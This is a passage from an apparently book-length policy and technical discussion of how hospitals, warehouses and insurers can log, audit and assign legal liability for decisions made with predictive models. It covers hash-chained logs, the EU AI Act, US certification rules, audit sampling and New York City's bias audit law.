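The hospital keeps the log and may have to pay compensation because of what it shows, so the patient has reason to worry that someone will edit it. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The invented codes below have four characters, while real ones commonly have 64.

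1. The software writes entry 1, the alert with its score and threshold, and computes its hash, 7c1e.
2. Entry 2 records that the doctor accepted after 35 seconds. The software adds 7c1e to this text and hashes the two together, which gives b350.
3. Entry 3, the prescription, carries b350 and gets a hash of its own, which goes into entry 4, and so on.
4. Later, someone changes the 35 seconds in entry 2 to 350. An inspector who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 02d9, but entry 3 still carries b350, so the inspector knows that someone altered the log.

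Someone who controls the whole log could hide a change to an entry by quickly recomputing every later hash. The hospital therefore has to lodge the latest hash regularly with an outsider, such as a regulator, and a warehouse company could lodge its own with a union. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked records of this kind in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In 1995 their company, Surety, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the *New York Times*, since nobody can recall and alter every copy of a newspaper. If the hospital lodges its hash at midnight, it can still rewrite that day's entries until then.

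The chain proves that nobody altered an entry after the hospital lodged the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If a warehouse manager enters false hours, as some at Amazon reportedly did, the chain will preserve them. A senior doctor might have told the junior one by telephone to stop questioning alerts, and if nobody recorded the call, the log would not show it. To test whether entries are true, an investigator has to compare them with records that other people keep, such as the pharmacy's note of when the antibiotics left its shelves or the haulier's record of when the lorry departed.

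### The logging rules in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include software that manages workers and much of the AI in medical devices. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems to record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the developer and deployer monitor the system in use. Developers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

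Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, include logs among hospitals' duties and put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. They cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the act. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as managing workers and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The warehouse's duty will therefore start eight months before the hospital's.

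These articles would not guarantee the hip patient a usable log. The act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The developer of a sepsis model could arguably comply with a log that omits what the screen showed or how long the doctor looked at it.

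Six months is also short. A patient in England usually has three years to start a negligence claim, the case against Amazon's French warehouses took six years, and the court in Lokken ordered UnitedHealth to produce some documents from as far back as 2017. Other laws require hospitals to keep medical records for years, but a hospital may not treat a score or the text of an alert as part of the medical record.

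The words "under their control" also cause a problem when records are split between organizations. If the sepsis model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the inputs and scores while the hospital holds the doctor's clicks and the outcome. Both could then comply with the act even though neither could reconstruct the decision alone. The purchase contract should therefore specify who keeps each field, for how long, and how quickly they must hand it over.

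### Model cards and the American rule

A log records what the model did, but the complaints office can't judge that without also knowing what the developer designed it to do. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card for this purpose. It is a short document that sets out a model's intended uses, its training and test data, its performance for different groups of people, and its known limits. Duke's "Model Facts" sheet for Sepsis Watch is a document of this kind. A good card for Epic's first sepsis model would have stated that the developer had identified sepsis from billing codes, so hospitals could have compared that definition with their own before buying.

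For about two years, American developers of health-record software had to provide something similar under a rule called HTI-1. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office in charge of certifying such software. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring.

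Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal, which also covered many other matters, drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model cards. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

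ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It based this on reports from developers, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, and developers bore the cost of writing the cards. ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside device review.

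Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That seems right for the hip patient's case, because a doctor covering three wards at two in the morning won't read 31 items, but a purchasing committee might have noticed that the model needed a complete list of medicines. How often clinicians opened the cards is weak evidence of whether the cards were useful to these staff. Better evidence would be how often a hospital rejected a tool or changed a threshold because of something in a card.

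Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises them to do at purchase and at every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers and may also have to pay more. Commenters warned that developers could sell the removed features as optional extras, and ONC expects developers to invest their savings instead of lowering prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

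ONC had also proposed to stop certifying software for "auditable events and tamper-resistance" (see the list of changes in Federal Register, 2025), but the final rule kept this requirement. Certified software must still log who viewed or changed a patient's record and protect that log from alteration. In the hip patient's case, the log would show when someone added the steroids to the record, but it would not have to include the model's score or the alert.

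HTI-1 never covered warehouses. In Europe, Article 13 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs. A company that builds its own staffing software, as Amazon does, is both developer and deployer, so there is no customer to ask for a model card.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

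Replaying a decision requires the model, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The developer could keep the file for each version and give the hospital a hash of it at installation. In a dispute, a court-appointed expert could check that the file matches the hash and run the patient's data through the model in confidence. The patient would learn whether the model reproduces her score without the model being published. She would still depend on the developer to keep old versions, so the contract should require this.

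The log also creates a second copy of health data, which someone could steal or read out of curiosity. Data protection law may require the hospital to delete it eventually, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the personal data separately and put only a hash of the data and a random number in the chain. The random number prevents anyone from recovering the data by guessing. The hospital can then delete the data and the number without breaking the chain. Nobody can reconstruct the decision after that, so the hospital should keep the data for as long as a complaint is possible.

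Storage is cheap. At 50 kilobytes a case, the hypothetical operation with 10,000 cases a day would accumulate about 183 gigabytes a year, which costs a few dollars a month to keep at ordinary cloud prices. Copies of X-rays would take far more space, but the log can hold a hash of each image and a pointer to the hospital's archive. The later outcome takes the most work to record. Spending five minutes finding out what happened after each of the 1,000 daily flags would take 5,000 minutes a day, and the ten reviewers have only 4,200 for the reviews themselves, so a deployer will probably follow up only a sample.

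### Logs as surveillance of operators

A log that can show whether the doctor had time to think can also show his managers how long he spends on everything. They could rank reviewers by seconds per flag, which would push reviewers to hurry, or punish anyone who takes less than a minute, which would teach reviewers to leave the alert open while they do something else. Either way, the time field would stop measuring review. Staff who expect trouble over an override will write "clinical judgement" as the reason every time.

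The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, yet the French ruling faulted Amazon for keeping every worker's indicators for 31 days. A company can probably comply with both, because the log needs only one entry for each transfer, not a history of every scan. If a worker receives a warning, the company can copy the figures behind it into the entry before deleting the rest.

The affected person does not always need the operator's name. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a bank customer who asked which employees had looked at his data was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights (Pankki S, C-579/21). By that reasoning, an insurer could give a European claimant the log entry with the reviewer's name removed, while its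 complaints office kept the full version.

Employers have a legitimate interest in review times. A deployer ought to notice an average like the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, and it can do so without knowing any doctor's name. The deployer could show managers only pooled times and open a named entry only when somebody disputes the decision it records. But managers control the system, so staff have little reason to trust this rule unless someone else can enforce it. For example, the names could be encrypted so that reading them requires two keys, one held by the company and the other by a union or works council.

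## Auditing and monitoring decisions in bulk

A decision log lets a complaints office reconstruct a disputed case. Most people who are wrongly flagged never complain, so a deployer has to check undisputed cases to learn how often its decisions are wrong. It cannot check them all, but it can learn a good deal by checking a few hundred.

### Estimating an error rate from a sample

If the deployer picks cases at random, the number it needs is

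*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the error rate it roughly expects and *d* is the margin it can accept on either side. The 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence, which means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would produce a range containing the true rate. For an error rate near 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03², or about 385 cases. At 12 minutes each, that is 77 hours, or eleven working days for one reviewer.

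The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the operation. A sample of 385 describes a month of 30,000 flags about as well as a year of 365,000, so as volume grows, an audit takes less and less work compared with reviewing every case. Rare errors take more work to measure. If 1 per cent of flags are wrong and the deployer wants a margin of 0.3 percentage points, it needs to review about 4,200 cases, which takes about 845 hours.

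The formula accounts only for chance, not for auditors' mistakes. If auditors catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags and never object to a right one, they will report an error rate of 8 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, however many cases they read. They should therefore judge each case before they see the recommendation, for the same reason that reviewers should.

A random sample also gives only a rough error rate for small groups. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the flags would contribute about 19 of the 385 cases. If two of those 19 were wrong, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 33 per cent. The deployer has to sample the group separately, which at 385 cases means another 77 hours. It must then weight each result by its share of all flags when it combines them. If 30 per cent of the group's flags are wrong and 9 per cent of everyone else's, the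 overall rate is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 9, or about 10 per cent. Pooling two samples of equal size without weighting would give 19.5 per cent.

Comparing a model's performance across groups takes less work when the model predicts something the deployer already records. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* describes how the University of California, Davis, health system checked a model that predicts unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits. The researchers compared predicted with actual visits over the following twelve months, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. They did not have to reread patient files to find out who had come to the emergency department.

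In the invented operation, the auditors must also look at the 9,000 cases a day that the model does not flag. Suppose 1 per cent of these, or 90 a day, should have been flagged. A random sample of 385 unflagged cases would contain about four of them, and the true number could plausibly be between 25 and 240 a day. That range is wide, but without the sample the deployer would have no estimate. The deployer could narrow it by sampling more cases from just below the threshold, where missed patients are probably more common, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. It should still sample some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a patient whose record lacks a vital test may score very low.

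### Seeded cases

If about 10 per cent of flags are wrong, an audit of 385 would find about 38 wrong ones, and the log would show how many of those the reviewers had overridden. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same audit would find about four, too few to judge the reviewers by. The deployer can then seed the queue with cases whose recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards.

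If reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded cases, their detection rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. In the earlier comparison, hurried review had to catch more than 56 per cent of errors to beat full review of the most doubtful flags. The whole interval is well below 56 per cent, so 50 seeded cases are enough to decide that comparison. But hurried review needed only 28 per cent to beat full review of a random selection, and because the interval includes 28 per cent, 50 cases are too few to show which is better.

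There are also too few seeded cases to rank the reviewers, because each of the ten would see only five. A reviewer who caught one of the five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. The pooled results are enough to judge the design of the job, which the managers control.

Seeded cases can cause harm if someone acts on them. A false sepsis alert on a real patient could lead to unneeded antibiotics, and a seeded denial could end someone's stay in a nursing home. To prevent this, the deployer can build the case from an old, closed file under an invented name, block any order or letter from leaving the system, and tell the reviewer about the test right after the decision. Seeded cases also take time from real ones. At 4.2 minutes each, 50 of them take three and a half hours, or 15 minutes a day if spread over two weeks. A junior doctor covering three wards at night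 has no time for tests, so a hospital should test its night staff away from the live queue, even though people probably take more care when they know it is a test.

Invented names would not work in the warehouse because the supervisor knows his workers. The software could instead recommend moving a real worker and cancel the transfer before telling them. This would test whether the supervisor objects, provided he has a way to learn about the injury.

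Designers can seed only the errors they have thought of. If nobody at the hospital had realised that prescriptions from family doctors were missing, nobody would have seeded a patient on steroids. Frequent seeding also makes wrong recommendations more common, and people spot common things more easily, so reviewers may do better during the test than they normally do. The deployer should tell staff that it uses seeded cases, but not when.

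### Control charts and override rates

Because patients, definitions and treatment change, an error rate measured in January may be out of date by June. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, helps distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. The deployer plots the error rate of each week's sample around a centre line set at the usual rate, with limits three standard errors above and below it. For a weekly sample of 385 cases and a usual rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 385), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the limits are 5.4 and 14.6 per cent. If the underlying rate has not changed, about three weekly results in a thousand will fall outside these limits.

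Limits that produce so few false alarms are slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rises to 12 per cent, a weekly sample will cross the upper limit only about one week in eighteen. By the time one does, the operation will have produced about 2,500 additional wrong flags. To detect small, lasting rises sooner, many users also treat eight weeks in a row above the centre line as a signal, or plot the running total of each week's excess.

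Some control charts need no reviewers, because the software can calculate measures such as the number of flags per day, the average score and the share of patients with no medicines listed. A jump in any of these is a reason to look closer, but it does not establish that decisions have become worse. Control charts also reveal only changes. They would miss the errors caused by the missing link to family doctors in the invented case, because the hospital never had that link and the errors were part of the centre line from the start.

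Managers often watch the override rate instead, because they can get it from the log with no extra work. The rate can stay the same while the decisions get worse, as in this invented example.

| Each day | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong flag | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong flags that took effect | 70 | 170 |

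If reviewers have time for only 50 overrides a day, or a target discourages them from making more, the override rate stays at 5 per cent while the number of people harmed more than doubles. A rising rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may be catching more errors or reversing more correct flags. To tell these apart, someone has to check a sample of both the overrides and the acceptances. Where the right answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, as with staff transfers, the deployer also needs randomised enforcement.

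### Two audit procedures

Sampling measures errors without explaining them. A broader audit examines how the system came to make them and who could have prevented them. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before it launches a product. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages, and illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a camera that takes a picture when people smile and the other a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

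1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which of the company's declared principles apply. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the social impact.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is responsible for which part, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways the system could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child to die.
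3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the product team has written the required documents, including a model card and a datasheet on the training data. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the team write it.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and file everything in a "design history file", a practice borrowed from makers of medical devices.

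In the example, the smile detector can go ahead once the engineers have trained it on more varied faces and made it opt-in for customers. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

For the invented warehouse, the list of failures would probably have included "selects a worker who must not lift", because any supervisor interviewed in the second stage could have mentioned it. But Raji and colleagues base their argument on the record of audits in aviation, medicine and finance, and do not measure whether their procedure prevents harm. They also do not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable or which systems should receive a full audit.

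*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (2022), by Xiaoxuan Liu, Ben Glocker and colleagues, adapts SMACTR for hospitals. It keeps the five stages but builds them around a clinical task. In scoping, the auditors state the model's intended use and expected benefit. In mapping, they follow the patient's path through the hospital and ask at each step what an error would do to the patient. They then collect the documents and earlier test results, and test the model in three ways. They read through its mistakes for common features (exploratory error analysis), compare its accuracy across groups chosen in advance (subgroup testing), and try deliberately difficult cases (adversarial testing). In reflection, they decide how to reduce the risks and when to audit again. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for the audit and to keep telling each other about errors.

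Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who helped write the procedure, later led a different group in applying it to a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. In their 2022 paper, the model had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists, and it reached 0.980 on images from another hospital. The audit found two obstacles to safe use that were not visible in the AUROC. The threshold chosen at the first hospital gave a quite different balance of errors at the second, and the model made more mistakes on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The study is good evidence that such an audit can find hidden faults, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary hospital's staff would find, because its leader had helped write the procedure.

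Exploratory error analysis would have been the most useful test for the hip patient, because subgroup testing by age and sex would have missed the steroids.

### How many hospitals check

Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out how many American hospitals test their models on their own patients. MedTech Dive reports that about 65 per cent, or 1,696 hospitals, used predictive models connected to their health records, and that 61 per cent of those had evaluated them for accuracy. Only 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). About 660 of these hospitals therefore used models without having checked their accuracy locally, even though the Epic studies found differences between hospitals that make a local check important.

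Hospitals' use of predictive AI has grown, and 71 per cent used it in 2024, according to ASTP, the federal health technology office also known as ONC. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that most of these hospitals now evaluate their models, but some do so more thoroughly than others. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* reports that large hospitals, urban hospitals and those in a larger system were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 37 per cent of small independent hospitals use the models, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals in a system. Small independent hospitals that do buy a model may have nobody to test it.

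A hospital's statement that it "evaluates" a model may mean little. In May and June 2026, researchers interviewed 27 American healthcare leaders for a report described in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Among organisations that had deployed other companies' AI, 92 per cent had evaluated it, but only 44 per cent of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that the tool fitted the workflow, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. The sample is small, but the same ambiguity probably affects the large surveys, because they rely on hospitals' own descriptions.

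Monitoring after launch can also start late. FAST, a radiology programme, began developing and deploying algorithms in 2019 but didn't begin monitoring them in earnest until spring 2024, according to *State of the AI*. The programme then wrote a separate plan for each algorithm, with performance targets and a hazard analysis.

The number of tools makes this harder. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds twelve or more a month. Reviewing a sample of 385 cases a year from each of the 70 would take about 5,400 hours, the work of three full-time people, and each month's additions would add another 920 hours a year. Mount Sinai in New York, which has more than 100 AI uses, gives the closest attention to riskier tools. A separate assurance lab tests them before deployment and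 monitors them afterwards.

Health insurers appear to do less. Mello and colleagues report that many do not document their models' accuracy or test them for bias. One large insurer has adopted 1,000 tools, which they think makes meaningful oversight unrealistic. At 77 hours each, a yearly sample for all 1,000 would occupy roughly 40 people. A large insurer could afford that, especially since many of the tools probably play no part in decisions about patients. Mello and colleagues warn against monitoring only speed and approval rates. They want insurers to check that a model's training data resemble their own members and that developers update the model when coverage rules change.

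### New York's mandatory audits

Hospitals mostly choose for themselves whether to audit, but New York City has made audits compulsory for some employers. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required those that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other laws.

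Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own use meets that test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, since publishing it could help someone sue.

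Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 11 auditors, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some audits hardly measured the tools. An auditor may use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and one generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit containing few or none of its own decisions.

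Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the published ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The two results are compatible because each report in the first study contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 70 per cent of reports would contain at least one that was.

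Missing data are a bigger problem, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150 and their ratio 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Assuming that all unidentified applicants belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumption is deliberately extreme, and when the researchers divided the unidentified applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

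Enforcement was weak as well. A New York State Comptroller review in December 2025 called enforcement by the responsible city agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency received very few complaints and made little use of the technical experts available to it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

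The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. By contrast, Connecticut's law, due to take effect in October 2027, requires notice to applicants and employees but no bias audit.

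New York City tried only a weak version of compulsory audits, so its experience is poor evidence against them in general, but it does show which omissions to avoid. A law on hospital or warehouse software could define its scope by what the software does, so that deployers could not avoid it by saying their staff make the real decisions. It could also require deployers to audit the software using their own cases and file the full report with a regulator. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this kind of central archive, partly because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

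### Incident reports

Audits check for errors on a schedule, while incident reports depend on somebody noticing an error and writing it down. Even conspicuous events such as falls often go unreported. *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool, Incident Reports, Manual Chart Review, and Patient-Reported Falls* found that voluntary reports captured 67 per cent of patients' falls in Swiss hospital samples, while staff who read the charts found 93 per cent. A wrong sepsis alert is harder to notice than a fall because the resulting prescription looks like any other.

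MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration, is the main American collection of reports on medical devices. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 of its reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 93 per cent concerned problems with the device, often with the data going into it. Only 7 per cent concerned the way people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. The database probably understates problems of use, because manufacturers file most of the reports and can notice a corrupted scan more easily than they can notice a doctor accepting bad advice.

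MAUDE also omits the many tools in health records that fall outside device review. It does not record how often a device was used, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its reports. Patients whom the model failed to flag rarely appear in it. The hip patient's bowel infection would probably not appear either, because doctors might never connect it with the software. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers all industries, draws largely on news stories, which favour dramatic cases. In the warehouse, the injury register would record the man's shoulder injury but not the program that sent him to lift parcels.

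Searching the logs can find errors that nobody reports. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes a method called retract-and-reorder. If a doctor orders a drug, cancels it within minutes and then orders it for someone else, the first order was probably for the wrong patient. A computer can count such sequences across millions of orders. A hospital could apply this method to decision support by counting how often doctors accept an alert, start antibiotics and stop them a few hours later. It would have to check a sample of these cases by hand, because new test results can also make a doctor stop treatment.

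### Who pays the auditor and who can stop the system

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the outcome, but an auditor who disappoints clients may not get the next contract. One of the auditors Gerchick and colleagues studied gave "pass" verdicts even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

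The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own environmental auditors. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and a smoke measurement is easier for a second inspector to repeat than a medical judgement. Still, a regulator could use the same design for hospital or hiring software by charging deployers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking some of their cases.

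Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies usually withhold from outsiders, but share the interests of the company they audit. Their findings go to the company's management, which decides whether to act. Mount Sinai's assurance lab likewise makes recommendations to a governance team. A deployer could have its own staff do the detailed work and an outsider recheck a random sample of it.

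An auditor who finds a serious fault needs someone with the power to act on it. That person should not depend on the savings the system brings, and should be able to act without first persuading the system's owners. The deployer can write a rule for this in advance. For example, if the sampled error rate exceeds the control limit of 14.6 per cent in two successive weeks, a named safety officer suspends the flags, and anyone who wants to restore them must sign a statement of their reasons.

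Suspending a model can also do harm. If a warehouse returns to the supervisor's own staffing plan for a night, a lorry may be late, and an insurer can keep paying for care while it investigates. But a hospital that turns off a sepsis model loses the true alerts along with the false ones. Before adopting the suspension rule, the hospital has to decide which nurses will make the extra checks and keep enough of them on the rota.

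## Dividing legal responsibility among developer, deployer and operator

Audits and the power to switch off a faulty model protect future patients, but the hip patient has to show that somebody is liable to get compensation for her bowel infection. She could sue the junior doctor who accepted the alert, the hospital that employs him, or the developer of the sepsis model. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly have to apply ordinary liability rules.

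### Three possible defendants

A claim against the doctor would be for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The duty is obvious. To show a breach, she has to persuade the court that a competent doctor in his position would have asked about her tablets. His lawyers will call an expert to say that sepsis can kill within hours and that a competent doctor treats first. Even if she proves a breach, she may lose on causation. The steroids explain her white-cell count but not her fast pulse, so he might have prescribed antibiotics even if he had asked.

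One way an injured patient can sue the hospital is through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for negligence that an employee commits at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. This gives her a defendant with money, but she still has to prove the doctor's negligence. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can give the hospital a defence.

She can also argue that the hospital itself was negligent. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts selecting, configuring, resourcing and supervising such systems among an institution's own duties. The threshold is probably her weakest argument, because a higher one would have spared her but missed other patients who did have sepsis. A court is unlikely to call 0.60 unreasonable if the managers can show how they weighed the two risks.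 The rota and the missing link to family doctors are better arguments, but she needs internal documents to show what the managers knew. Her case would be stronger if the hospital had never tested the model on its own patients, since most American hospitals with such models say they have. She would still have to show that a test would have revealed the problem with steroids.

An injured patient would sue the developer under product liability law, which makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Even if it is, one wrong alert does not prove a defect, because a model with a positive predictive value of 20 per cent raises four false alarms for every true one when it works as intended. The patient would have to show that a safer design was possible, such as an alert that listed the records the model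 lacked, or that the warning was inadequate. For drugs and medical devices, American law often lets the manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. The developer will therefore cite the page of the manual that says the model needs a complete list of medicines. The patient can reply that the managers who bought the software may have read that page, but the doctor never saw it.

A patient injured after a doctor relied on a model's alert could lose against the doctor, the hospital and the developer even if each of them contributed to her injury. If the court finds that a reasonable doctor would have trusted the alert, her claim against the doctor fails, and so does her claim that the hospital is vicariously liable for his negligence. She then has to prove that the hospital itself was negligent or that the model was defective, and the hospital and the developer hold most of the evidence.

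### When the doctor rejects a correct alert

Suppose another patient scores 0.70 and does have sepsis. The doctor dismisses the alert, treatment starts six hours late, and the patient loses a leg. The software worked, and the hospital supplied a warning and a doctor to read it. The claim is therefore against the doctor, with the hospital liable as his employer. A breach is easier to prove here because the decision log records the alert and the dismissal.

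The claim may still fail on causation. If prompt antibiotics save the leg in only 40 per cent of such cases, this patient would probably have lost it anyway, and courts in England and some American states would award nothing for the loss. But a doctor who wrongly rejects an alert cannot share the blame with the hospital and the developer, as one who wrongly accepts an alert might be able to.

### The injured warehouse worker

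The worker who hurt his shoulder again may not need to prove that anyone was at fault. In almost every American state, workers' compensation pays the medical bills and part of the lost wages for injuries at work, and in exchange the worker generally cannot sue his employer. He has to show that lifting parcels caused the injury, but not why the software chose him. This is faster and more certain than a lawsuit, but nobody has to explain the threshold or the missing injury records. He could still sue an outside developer. If his employer had built the software itself, as Amazon does, he usually could not sue it over the software either.

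In England he could sue the company for negligence. An employer there has a duty to provide a safe system of work, and cannot escape it by delegating the task to a supervisor or a software supplier. The supervisor and the model had no record of the injury, but the company's personnel office did, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have known. This makes his claim look stronger than the hip patient's. Neither system would by itself remove the warning for slow packing from his record.

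### How mock jurors judge doctors

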